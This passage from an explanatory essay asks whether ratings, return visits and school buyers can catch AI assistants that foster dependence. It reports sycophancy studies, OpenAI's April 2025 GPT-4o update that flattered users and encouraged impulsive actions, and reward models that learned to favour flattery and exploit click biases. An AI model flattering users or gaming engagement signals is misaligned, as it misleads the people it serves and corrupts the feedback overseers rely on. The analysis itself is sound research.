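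7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and risk of a false alarm. The part in square brackets reflects how much scores vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a loss half as large takes about four times the sample.

The last two rows of the table use results from the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues, and the bottom row has the more believable estimate. The first row is an invented example of a very large loss.

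| Solved alone after practice without AI | Solved alone after practice with AI | Test problems needed in each condition | Weeks per condition at ten problems a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | about 10 | 1 |
| 74% | 57% | about 120 | 12 |
| 77% | 71% | about 835 | 84 |

With the middle figures, a student who tested herself on ten problems a week would need nearly half a year to complete both conditions. With the more believable figures in the last row, she would need more than three years, which is longer than the course lasts.

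She could change her habits on weaker evidence than a scientist would require. She might just try twelve problems on topics she had studied with the assistant and twelve on topics she had studied without it. If the assistant reduced her chance of solving a problem from 74% to 57%, she would do worse on the assisted topics about three times in four. But she would also do worse on them about four times in ten if the assistant made no difference. Harm of that size would therefore make this result less than twice as likely. The result might justify some suspicion, but a hard topic or a bad night's sleep would explain it almost as well.

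A student who uses the assistant for everything can't make even this comparison. If she studies some topics without it, she may choose the easy ones, which would make the assistant look worse than it is. She could avoid this bias by tossing a coin to decide whether to use the assistant for each topic, but few students would do that.

Noticing is much easier when people often work without the assistant, get a clear score and the loss is large. Someone learning a language with an AI translator finds out how much she has learned whenever she talks to her neighbour. A programmer with ten years' experience knows roughly how long a task used to take her, so she may notice within a day or two of losing her assistant that she has become slower. Chess players at clubs regularly play against people and get a clear result each time, which probably helps explain why the players in the 12-week study understood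 their situation so well.

But regular tests don't guarantee that users will change course. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on a study of 26,000 students who took closed-book exams every month. Six months after students first used AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their monthly exam scores had dropped by 20%. Scores on the high-stakes entrance exams also fell, and the decline took about two years to reach its full size of 18% to 24%.

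These students had frequent tests, clear scores and a large loss. If enough of them had responded to their monthly results by changing how they used AI, the damage should have started to shrink, but on the entrance exams it kept growing. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because the researchers relied on students' own reports of when they started using AI and had to assume that users would otherwise have progressed like students who had not yet started. If students turned to AI because they were already struggling, the researchers would have found a decline that AI had not caused. The averages could also hide a minority who changed their habits.

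The homework scores suggest one reason students might not have acted. A student who got higher marks on every assignment while doing badly on her exams could easily have decided that she understood the material and was just bad at exams.

### Blaming the right thing

To trace a problem to the assistant, a user needs to judge how it affects her. People can misjudge even its effect on how long a task takes, which is easier to judge than its effect on their skill.

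Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied American adults doing simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a spelling mistake in a sentence. Across easy and slightly harder tasks, people expected AI to save them an average of 56 seconds, but it saved only 7.5 seconds, a saving too small to be statistically reliable. On the easiest tasks, people who used AI took 10 seconds longer than those who worked alone, partly because typing or pasting in their requests took time.

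In a further experiment with 592 people, the researchers tested whether people learn from using AI that working alone can be faster on easy tasks. They had some participants complete two tasks with AI and others complete two alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had just used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose AI took about 7 seconds longer.

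The experiment lasted one session, so it doesn't show what people would conclude after a month. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have just carried on with whatever they had been doing. Participants also had little chance to learn from experience, because the timer was hidden and nobody did the same task both ways. A visible clock might have corrected the mistake. But many everyday users are in much the same position, because few people time themselves adding two numbers, and someone who pastes a sum into a chatbot has no reason to redo it by hand.

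Changes in skill are harder for users to trace because they must also work out which of their habits is responsible. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, examined 52,000 players on an online chess platform who could ask an AI to analyse their finished games. The players were far more likely to ask after a success than after a failure, even though feedback on successes made their later play worse and feedback on failures improved it.

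*Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) explains that analysis on the platform, lichess.org, is free and comes from Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human player. Each game also had a clear result, yet most players chose to study the wrong games. A player could infer from a falling rating that something was wrong, but not that she should have studied her defeats instead of her victories. The players decided when to request analysis, so part of the effect may reflect differences between players or between the periods when they requested it.

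The misinformation study raises a similar difficulty. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to be more accurate on fake items later, but slightly less accurate while they were talking to it. Rani and colleagues looked at many kinds of conversation and found only a modest correlation, so this could easily be chance. If the pattern is real, a user who judged the chatbot's methods by how well she was doing at the time would think the questions were hurting her accuracy, even though they would improve it later.

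### Whether willingness to return adds evidence

Defenders might hope that users' behaviour will show what is wrong even if users can't say it. A student might give an answer a thumbs up but gradually stop opening the app. Her return visits would then show something that her ratings didn't, provided the two measures can diverge.

Two series of experiments on sycophancy suggest that repeat users often don't notice harm and change course. The experiments show how users rate an assistant that does something pleasant but harmful, and how much they want to use it again. They concern personal advice, not skill, so they can't show whether anyone became less able to work alone.

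Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 804 people read an AI's response to a made-up dispute and another 800 discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI. In each experiment, some people got an AI that took the user's side and others got one that didn't. Those who discussed their own conflicts with the agreeable AI were afterwards more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In both experiments, people rated the agreeable AI's responses about 9% higher for quality, trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again.

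A company would have found both the ratings and users' intention to return encouraging, but the second would have added little evidence to the first. Suppose each measure favours the worse assistant 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 9% of the time, so agreement would be reassuring. But if both depend on how pleasant the conversation was, they could be wrong together 30% of the time.

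Participants gave both answers right after a single conversation, before they had seen what became of their friendship. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total. In the longest, 1,364 people either discussed personal problems with an AI in twelve sessions over three weeks or were in a control group with no AI. The researchers randomly assigned AI users to an AI that agreed with them, a neutral one or one that challenged their views.

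People with the agreeable AI consistently found their conversations more helpful than people with the other two, and they felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family.

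The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had preregistered it only as an exploratory measure, so it needs replication. But the gap in helpfulness ratings did not narrow over three weeks of use. We would expect this if users have trouble tracing changes in their lives to the chatbot. A person who finds her friends slightly less satisfying than she used to has no obvious reason to suspect a chatbot that is pleasant to talk to.

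Giving people alternatives did not help much either. In another of the studies, 500 people had three exchanges with each of the three AIs and then chose one to continue with. The agreeable one was chosen by 54.6% of them. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The conversations were long enough for people to compare how they felt, but not to compare the results of following each AI's advice.

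Return visits are therefore most informative when the user has learned something new since her last rating. If the accounting student opens the app again an hour later, she is mostly repeating her earlier verdict, but canceling after she fails a practice test gives the provider information that her thumbs up could not have contained. Similarly, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, return visits reveal value only if users accurately judge what a visit is worth.

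Neither set of experiments tested whether people would come back of their own accord. Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions, and Ibrahim and colleagues paid a $10 bonus for completing all twelve sessions. The chess players had more freedom over how much they practised, and their behaviour is more encouraging for defenders. They asked for more and more help within each game, but they played 24% fewer games than the players without the button. Their dissatisfaction showed in how many games they played, but not in their requests for help. The app's developers could recognise this only because they had randomly withheld the button from other players. If they had given it to everyone, they would have seen its use more than double in 12 weeks.

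## Ratings and return visits in deployed assistants

A company that gives everyone the same assistant has no comparison group like the one in the chess study. It has ratings, return visits and complaints, though from millions of people instead of a few hundred. Records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta give some idea of what these signals can detect. The records mostly concern flattery and bad advice, which are easier to find in a transcript than a lost skill, so they are only indirect evidence about dependence.

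### Approval of conversations that could mislead

As mentioned earlier, Claude users gave unusually high approval to potentially harmful conversations. This finding comes from more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues used an AI classifier to grade each one for three kinds of potential harm. The assistant might distort a user's beliefs, for example by agreeing that the neighbours are spying on her. It might make a value judgment for her, such as whether her partner is a bad person. Or it might take over an action that expresses her values, for example by writing an entire breakup message for her.

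The researchers then calculated how often each group of conversations received a thumbs up rather than a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher thumbs-up rate than the average for all rated conversations, and this was consistent across topics.

Ratings differed more when there were signs that the harm had already happened. Approval was well below average where users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values. These users often expressed regret, for example about sending a message the assistant had drafted. But approval was still above average where users had adopted false beliefs.

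This partly supports the defenders' second reply, that repeat users notice harm and respond to it. People who discovered they had acted on bad advice did rate it lower. But someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory thinks the assistant helped her see the truth, so she has no reason to complain. Similarly, an accounting student has reason to complain if she fails a practice test and blames the finished formulas, but not if she reads them and wrongly concludes that she could have written them.

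The low ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the classifier looked for regret in the same conversations that users were rating. Someone who writes that the assistant made her do something stupid and then clicks thumbs down has expressed the same opinion twice. The result doesn't show how many people who come to regret something return to say so, and Sharma and colleagues point out that many may not.

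Adopted false beliefs, the harm that users failed to mark down, also seem to be more common than misaligned actions. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, the classifier found signs of an adopted false belief in 0.048% and of a misaligned action in 0.018%. These figures count only cases that left a trace in a single conversation, so the true ratio could be quite different.

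Users can have good reason to approve of a conversation that has potential for harm. For example, a woman who asks whether her partner's behaviour is abusive may get a blunt but correct answer and be right to value it. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't see how the same person would have rated a more careful response. People who ask for reassurance may simply give higher ratings in general.

The users who click thumbs up or down are a small, self-selected group, and their reasons for clicking can change. The share of rated conversations with potential for harm rose during the year, especially after May 2025. One explanation Sharma and colleagues consider is that models were making fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people clicked to complain, and personal conversations became a larger share of those rated. A company that compares this year's ratings with last year's may therefore be comparing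 ratings from different kinds of users.

None of this measures skill. Sharma and colleagues' categories deliberately exclude losses of skill like the navigator's. A student who pastes in an exercise and gets a correct formula would not appear in any of them, and her thumbs up would count toward the average rating.

### What a preference model made of such responses

High ratings for harmful responses affect an assistant's training only if they influence what the company rewards. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They used 360 invented conversations, chosen as likely to draw out potentially harmful responses, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each. They then used the preference model to select the response it scored highest from increasingly large groups of these responses.

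The more responses a preference model chooses from, the more its preferences affect which one it picks. Suppose each response to a request has a 50% chance of being harmful. A model that always ranked harmful responses lowest would pick one only if all the responses were harmful, which would happen 25% of the time with two responses, about 6% with four and less than 1% with eight. A model that always ranked harmful responses highest would pick one 75%, 94% and more than 99% of the time. A model whose rankings were unrelated to harm would pick one 50% of the time, however many responses it chose from.

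The actual preference model behaved much like the indifferent one. As the groups grew, the share of harmful responses among its choices did not change substantially. This is better than the thumbs data might suggest, and it shows that a company can collect ratings that favour harmful responses without building a preference model that strongly favours them.

But if an assistant already tends to tell people what to do, training it with an indifferent preference model would leave that tendency roughly where it was. The flat average could also hide a strong preference for the harmful response on some requests, offset by the opposite preference on others. Sharma and colleagues add that their method of identifying harmful responses was unreliable and sometimes classified responses differently when there was no apparent difference between them.

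### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known test of whether reputation corrects an assistant began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

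In OpenAI's usual checks before release, automated evaluations were generally positive, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a randomised test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, monitored early use over the next two days, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

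Defenders can reasonably see this as a success for reputation. The fault was public for less than a week. Users could see it without technical knowledge, because the assistant was praising ordinary questions and they could compare it with the version they had used a few days earlier. In terms of the five conditions, the harm was visible, users traced it to the assistant and complained, and the provider responded, all before many customers would have had time to switch.

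Critics can point out that the ratings had favoured the faulty version, but return visits apparently had too. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a version that staff called "HH" won the randomised tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too sycophantic, but managers approved it to prioritise engagement. In its own account, OpenAI attributes the decision to users' positive signals and doesn't mention return rates. The Times report is consistent with the experiments in which people said they were more willing to return to an AI that took their side.

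These two readings are compatible, because ratings and public complaints weight users differently. A thumbs up from someone mildly pleased cancels a thumbs down from someone appalled. On social media, strong feelings count for more, because the appalled user can post a screenshot that a million people see, while the mildly pleased user posts nothing. This helps a minority that notices a large harm, as in the earlier calculation, but it helps much less if the people with the most to lose haven't noticed anything.

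Complaints of this kind also come late. Users in a small test don't know their version differs from everyone else's, so they are unlikely to start a public discussion of it. That discussion began only after release, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Three days of flattery did little lasting harm to most of them, but a fault that did harm quickly would have reached a great many people before anyone corrected it.

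It is also unclear how much credit the public deserves. The Decoder describes a massive backlash, while OpenAI says it looked at early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. Its testers had already raised doubts, and user complaints may mainly have shown managers that the testers were right. If so, the episode is evidence for combining public criticism with expert judgment, and weaker evidence of what criticism can do alone.

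The correction also did not remove all the sycophancy. The version that OpenAI restored had its own problems, according to The Decoder, and the company later brought back a warmer tone because users missed it. Customers reacted badly to a sudden increase in flattery, but some also objected when there was too little.

A decline in skill would be much harder to correct in this way. The student's ability to write formulas would fade gradually, not overnight when OpenAI releases an update, and she couldn't post a screenshot of the decline. If an assistant gave slightly more complete answers each month, no single version would provoke a backlash, and many users would see each version as an improvement.

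OpenAI has since changed its procedures, promising to test for sycophancy before release and to block a launch over behavioural problems even when user tests look good. The company can often recognise sycophancy by reading the model's responses. Dependence is harder to test for, because a finished formula looks the same whether it goes to a student or a sales manager. To find out whether the formula does harm, OpenAI would have to follow the people who received it.

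### How users catch an assistant flattering them

The GPT-4o update was too conspicuous to show much about how well people detect ordinary flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied what members of r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum, wrote about sycophancy in the second half of 2025. They searched for 73 related words and collected 3,600 posts with about 140,000 comments.

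Many users noticed stock phrases of praise at the start of responses. Others ran small experiments. One proposed bad start-up ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and reported that it supported them all. Some gave the same request to Claude or Gemini, compared older and newer versions of ChatGPT, or noticed that it gave the opposite answer when they asked the question differently.

This is encouraging evidence that ordinary users can investigate an assistant without a laboratory. Most of their methods provide a comparison that a single response lacks. The founder could test the assistant with a plan he already knew was bad, and he had the result within a minute. A student has no equivalent way to find out what she would have learned from an explanation. She could ask another assistant for the same formula, but if both gave it to her, she would learn only that both were correct.

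Even flattery can go undetected for a long time. ChatGPT's praise had convinced another user that a project would succeed. When they learned that the praise was unreliable, they lost all motivation and gave up the project. A thumbs up given in the months before that discovery would have been sincere.

Users who detected flattery responded in several ways, some easier for a provider to notice than others. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions, such as telling ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning. Some people moved to another assistant or stopped using AI for personal conversations. Others learned to skip the compliments, which would leave almost no trace in the provider's records.

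Custom instructions are a good way for users to reduce flattery for themselves, but they may make the default less likely to be corrected for everyone else. The most observant users have less reason to complain about the default once they have stopped the flattery in their own chats. The people who still use the default will tend to be those who haven't noticed the flattery or who like it.

By the researchers' estimate, 9.96% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% expressed negative ones, so a company reading this forum would not have found a clear demand for change. Some of those who valued the behaviour were isolated or in distress, and described the assistant's approval as support they couldn't get elsewhere.

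Those percentages are rough because the researchers got them by matching words against lists. They also describe people who chose to write about flattery, or something close to it, on a forum for enthusiasts, so they can't show what share of all ChatGPT users ever notice it.

### Return visits as a measure of success

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says that spending less time in the product is often a sign of success. But OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it sees this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

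Return visits are a better measure than time spent because, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people who regret their visits can stay away. OpenAI's reasoning is sound for the sales manager, who returns with next month's report if the formulas work and goes elsewhere if they don't.

Return visits can favour the wrong assistant for students. Suppose 100 students use an assistant that gives finished formulas and 100 use one that teaches. In each group, 20 are dissatisfied and leave within a month. The other 80 in the first group keep coming back because they still can't write formulas. In the second group, 30 learn enough to stop needing help and 50 keep coming back.

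| | Finished formulas | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Left dissatisfied | 20 | 20 |
| Left because they had learned enough | 0 | 30 |
| Still returning | 80 | 50 |

The first assistant retains 80% of its students and the second 50%, although the same number of students were dissatisfied with each. A company that looked only at return visits would count the second assistant's 30 greatest successes as failures.

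The real result could go the other way, because students who learn to write simple formulas may come back with harder questions or recommend the assistant to friends. If all 30 who had learned enough came back with harder questions, the two assistants would tie at 80, and the one that teaches would lead if those students also brought friends. Which effect is larger probably depends on the subject. People have little reason to ask about converting units once they have learned how, but they can always find a harder programming project. A company could learn more by asking people who leave why they left, or by checking whether those who return are still asking the same kind of question.

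OpenAI says it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, so that it doesn't rely on whether users liked an answer at the time. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first account of the GPT-4o episode, it promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Neither statement explains how the company measures these things. A satisfaction rating given after six months would reflect whatever the user had discovered by then, but not a loss she had never noticed.

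Commercial pressure could also affect which measures companies prioritise. The Decoder, again summarising the New York Times, reports that daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success under the head of ChatGPT. In October 2025 he reportedly declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a target gives staff little reason to count it as a success when a student no longer needs the product.

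### Why Meta stopped short of training directly on clicks

Meta's experience suggests that clicks are a poor training signal, even for a company that openly wants more engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. People use these characters for entertainment and company, so the team aimed to get them chatting more regularly and at greater length. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on both counts in week-long randomised tests.

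The team built models to predict several user reactions, including whether someone would give a response a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. These two predictions generally agreed well with the preferences of trained annotators. But the team found it unsafe to use such models directly as rewards, because the assistant could learn to exploit biases in when and why people click.

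One of these biases, especially relevant to teaching, is that users often gave a thumbs up to the concrete answer at the end of a conversation but not to a clarifying question at the start. The model that predicted thumbs therefore learned to favour long answers over questions. It also learned to favour flattery, because users tended to click while saying goodbye, when thanks and flattery are common.

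A tutor might ask the accounting student four questions, after which she works out the formula and the tutor confirms it. She is delighted and gives the confirmation a thumbs up. Only one of the tutor's five messages gets a thumbs up, although she learned mostly from the four questions. An assistant that gives her the formula immediately gets a thumbs up for its only message. The student may have rated both sessions with her long-term interests in mind, but a model that learns which single messages earn a thumbs up would assign little value to the questions.

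Developers could reduce this bias by crediting every message in a conversation that ends well. Nie and colleagues trained on one response at a time, which was simpler. Spreading the credit would also reward any useless or flattering messages that came before the good one, so this approach would help most if the developer had other evidence about which messages taught something.

The other two biases involved the context of a response. The balance of positive and negative reactions varied with the activity, such as romantic role-play or making images, so a model could predict reactions from the activity without assessing the response. Models also gave too much weight to whether the user had seemed happy earlier in the conversation.

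Nie and colleagues' results also support part of the defenders' first reply, that training on many judgments lets individual errors cancel. Three annotators compared the same pairs of responses for how engaging they were. The researchers trained one preference model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on one randomly chosen opinion about each pair. On test pairs with unanimous verdicts, both models were right about 71% of the time, compared with 67% for a model without this training, so the disagreements evidently did little damage. However, more data won't remove the bias against clarifying questions, because users who skip the thumbs up after one all push the model in the same direction.

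Training too hard on a preference model can also backfire. Meta's reward model scored responses from the twelfth version of its characters higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% on internal ones. When Meta tested this version on the public, the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats an unusually high predicted win rate as a warning and tries to keep it below 65%.

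The team caught this mistake because its tests measured engagement directly. If the twelfth version had made people worse at writing their own messages, the tests would not have detected it. Nie and colleagues object to user signals because the signals are noisy and easy to exploit. They don't cite long-term harm as a reason to avoid them, and they still use predicted thumbs and continued conversations to help select training examples.

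### Tests that end too soon

A one-week test can show whether people like a new version of an assistant, but it may be too short to show how the assistant affects them. A week's test of the chess app's button would have shown that the button was popular and that players did better in training games. Among the 26,000 students with monthly exams, the drop in entrance exam scores took about two years to reach its full size.

 

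During a 12-week test, a company might replace the version of the assistant that users started with. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks, and Meta released eight versions of its characters in nine months.

A company could get around this by testing a policy instead of a version. It might randomly choose some willing students to get hints before answers for a year, through every update, and occasionally invite them and a comparison group to try a few problems alone. The results would come too late for the version the students began with, but could inform the default for later versions.

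### Learning from reactions when users can check the result

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) gives a small-scale example of both problems: tests that end too soon and users who can't see what went wrong. Kongsilp had small language models do a day's work for simulated users, then train each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In most of the experiments, the model shopped in a simulated online store, where the user knew whether the purchase was right. A separate model read the user's reaction and selected the attempts to train on.

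In one experiment, some users who got nothing they wanted still thanked the assistant warmly for trying before they left, and the separate model misclassified their thanks as approval. Three of the five shopping models were trained on such failures on the first night. They almost stopped buying anything and never recovered.

Kongsilp then built a version that first asked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. After two weeks, four of five shopping models scored between 53 and 60 out of 100, close to the 63 reached by models that learned from the true outcomes. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, a decline that a two-week test would have missed. They fell even though few of their lessons came from failures, and Kongsilp doesn't know why.

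The method did worse in a customer-service simulation, where customers could see the conversation but not the company's database. One customer asked the assistant to cancel all upcoming flights and sincerely thanked it, although it hadn't completed the task. The separate model read such thanks correctly, but about 80% of the conversations it approved were failures. The larger of the two models Kongsilp tested fell from completing 23% of its test tasks to 4% after 30 days.

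Some of that fall had other causes, since the same model also dropped from 23% to 13% when it learned only from true successes. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. The two simulations also differ in far more than what users can see. Shopping models mainly had to learn to complete a purchase, while customer service involved several kinds of task and written rules. Real people may also be less polite than simulated ones. The finding that most of the conversations in which users thanked the assistant were failures is more secure, because it doesn't depend on how the model changed afterwards.

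Kongsilp concludes that developers should trust a user's judgment only where the user could check the result, and should otherwise combine it with outcomes that someone can verify. Later actions, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking, might help, because people don't usually do these things out of politeness.

A user can judge some results of an assistant's help better than others. Suppose a student asks for a formula to solve an accounting exercise. If the exercise comes with the correct total, she can check the formula in seconds, and her thumbs up is good evidence that it works. To check whether she has learned to write one herself, she would have to try the next exercise without the assistant.

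## Whether schools and other educational buyers select for learning

The third reply to the worry about dependence is that educational buyers select for learning. It relies on their ability to test students without the assistant. A university can set every accounting student the next exercise in a supervised exam, compare the results, and refuse to renew the contract if the students learned little. Educators also tend to prefer hints where students prefer direct help, as the programming survey suggested.

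For such buyers to correct the problem, they have to measure learning, choose tools by it, and control what students actually use.

### How universities judge teaching

Universities choose between teachers as well as between AI assistants, and many American ones judge teachers partly by students' evaluations. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) compared such evaluations with students' later achievement at the US Air Force Academy.

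The academy assigns students to professors at random, and everyone who teaches a required course uses the same syllabus and exams. In introductory calculus, each professor also marks the same question for every student, so a lenient marker can't favour his own class. All students, including those who plan to major in the humanities, then have to take further courses that build on calculus.

Carrell and West used data on 10,534 students to estimate how much each calculus professor raised students' marks in calculus and in later courses. A professor one standard deviation better than average on either measure raised the relevant marks by only about 5% of a standard deviation. Students gave better evaluations to professors who raised calculus marks, and worse ones to professors who raised marks in later courses. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best evaluations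 and the seventh-best calculus results.

Students of senior professors did worse in calculus but better afterwards. Carrell and West can only speculate about why. Professors saw the calculus exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have taught closely to it while senior colleagues covered the ideas more broadly.

The size of the conflict between calculus results and later results is uncertain. Carrell and West report a correlation of −0.68 between professors' rankings on the two sets of results, but they base the rankings on statistically smoothed estimates. The variances they report imply an underlying correlation of only about −0.15, which could be due to chance. The result for evaluations is firmer. On each of six questions, professors with better scores had students who did worse later, although three of the six associations were only marginally significant. Across all subjects,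 Carrell and West call evaluations poor predictors of later achievement, a milder conclusion than the one for calculus.

Universities still use these evaluations in promotion and tenure decisions. They also have students' grades from later courses, but at most universities students choose their own professors, so a simple comparison of those grades would not separate the effect of the teaching from the ability of the students.

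The study also suggests that exam marks can mislead a buyer. If a university chose an accounting assistant by students' exam marks in the introductory course, it might pick one that prepared them for that exam and little else. The university would learn more from their marks in the next course, but it may have renewed the contract before those marks are available.

### What parents can see

Parents choosing a school face a similar problem. *Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?* (Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 250,000 applicants to New York City high schools, who could each rank up to 12 programmes. It separated a school's effectiveness, meaning how much the school improved its pupils' results, from how well those pupils would have done anyway.

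Popular schools tended to be effective, but they also had able pupils. Among schools with similarly able pupils, families showed no preference for the more effective ones, whether the researchers measured effectiveness by test scores or by later outcomes such as college attendance.

Published averages can mislead even parents who care about learning. In an invented example, one school takes pupils who would average 70 elsewhere and adds 2 points, while another takes pupils who would average 55 and adds 8. Their published averages are 72 and 63, so the first looks better. Yet a child who would otherwise score 60 would get 62 at the first school and 68 at the second.

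Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that parents may treat able classmates as a sign of good teaching. At the time, the city's school reports included test results but not how much pupils had improved.

Campos (2026), in *Social Interactions, Information, and Preferences for Schools*, tested what happens when parents can distinguish a school's effectiveness from the ability of its pupils. The experiment covered roughly 20,000 eighth-graders in Los Angeles. Campos used videos to explain the distinction, then gave randomly chosen families information about effectiveness, pupil ability, or both. Before this, parents had typically underestimated the schools' effectiveness and overestimated the pupils' ability.

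The information moved families' choices toward more effective schools. Their children later had higher test scores, and enrolment in four-year colleges rose by about 10% from its previous level. However, choices changed only in middle schools where a large share of families received the information. In those schools, families who hadn't received it changed their choices about as much as those who had, apparently because parents discussed it.

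This is encouraging for defenders, because it suggests that parents will choose based on how much children learn once they can see that information. For an AI tutor, the equivalent would be how much better children work alone after a term with it than similar children who didn't have it. Parents will rarely find that in app store reviews.

### What school districts ask sellers to show

American school districts buy for thousands of pupils at once and have staff to assess products. In CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey by an association of school technology leaders, 56% of districts said they require product safety information from vendors. Fewer require information on other signs of quality, such as whether evidence supports the design. Bellwether's *State Education Agency Resource Guide* (2026) describes a similar gap for AI tools, with plenty of frameworks for judging their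 safety but little for judging whether they work.

Districts probably start with safety because they can read a privacy policy in an afternoon, whereas finding out whether pupils learned takes at least a term. The Gates Foundation's *Buying blind* claims that vendors' demonstrations, recommendations from other districts, cost and brand drive purchases, and that independent evidence of results rarely does. But the claim comes from the outline of a research project, so it is closer to a hypothesis than a finding.

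Districts may be getting more demanding as their budgets shrink. According to eSchool News' *Districts are more selective about edtech tools* (2025), a report from the software company Instructure found that district leaders want evidence that every tool they adopt is effective. However, leaders can want this evidence without requiring it before they buy.

The threat of cancellation also seems weak. FutureEd's *Three Lessons School Districts Have Learned About Contracting for Results* notes that much school software goes unused, yet administrators frequently renew the contracts. If they renew software that goes unused, they are unlikely to cancel a popular assistant for teaching a little less than a rival.

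Some districts have tried to give vendors a financial incentive to improve learning. Under an outcomes-based contract, part of the vendor's payment depends on whether students use the product and meet agreed academic goals (FutureEd, *What Happens When Tutoring and EdTech Vendors' Pay Depends on Student Results?*). The Southern Education Foundation (2026), which promotes these contracts, counted 46 of them in 2025, worth $28 million. Vendors earned 70% of the money that depended on results, and districts kept the rest when students fell short.

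The figure doesn't show how many pupils would have met the goals without the product. The contracts are also a tiny part of the market. In *Accountability in Action*, the Southern Education Foundation puts districts' spending on education services at more than $70 billion a year, and $28 million is about 0.04% of that.

Vendors have reasons to avoid outcomes-based contracts, which tie their pay to pupils' results. For *Exploring the Potential of Outcomes-Based Contracting*, Lu, Groom-Thomas and Loeb interviewed district leaders and vendors in an early pilot with tutoring services. The contracts improved the tracking of results and helped match services to pupils' needs, but they were complicated and put vendors at financial risk. Education Week (2026) reports that a company might lose money because a trained teacher left and the replacement needed time to learn the platform. A vendor with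 a good tutoring service can therefore earn less than one with a mediocre service that works in a better-run school.

The choice of goal matters as much as the size of the payment. If the contract pays for scores on a test given right after each unit, the vendor has a reason to prepare pupils narrowly for that test, as some of the calculus professors may have done.

### Products that a careful buyer might choose

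If more districts did pay for lasting learning, they could find AI products worth buying. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools, who practised maths on Eedi's platform. Pupils who got the first question of a unit wrong received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats, a human tutor wrote the messages. In others, LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted them, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one.

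When pupils tried the same question again, they succeeded about equally often after chatting with LearnLM (93.0%) as with human tutors alone (91.2%). A difference appeared only at the start of the next topic, where pupils who had chatted with LearnLM got the first question right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for human tutors alone and 56.2% for written hints. A school that checked only whether pupils corrected their mistakes would have missed this difference.

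The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors is uncertain, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 12.4. The organisations that ran the trial also made the products. Pupils used LearnLM only through human tutors, so the trial did not test what a school would get if it bought the model without them. The tutors accepted about three-quarters of its messages with almost no change. When they did intervene, they most often adjusted the pace before further questions exasperated a pupil.

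Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its general Gemini models. This reduces the earlier doubt that a product for schools might leave the general assistant unchanged. But a model that can teach well may still give finished answers by default, because most of its users want them.

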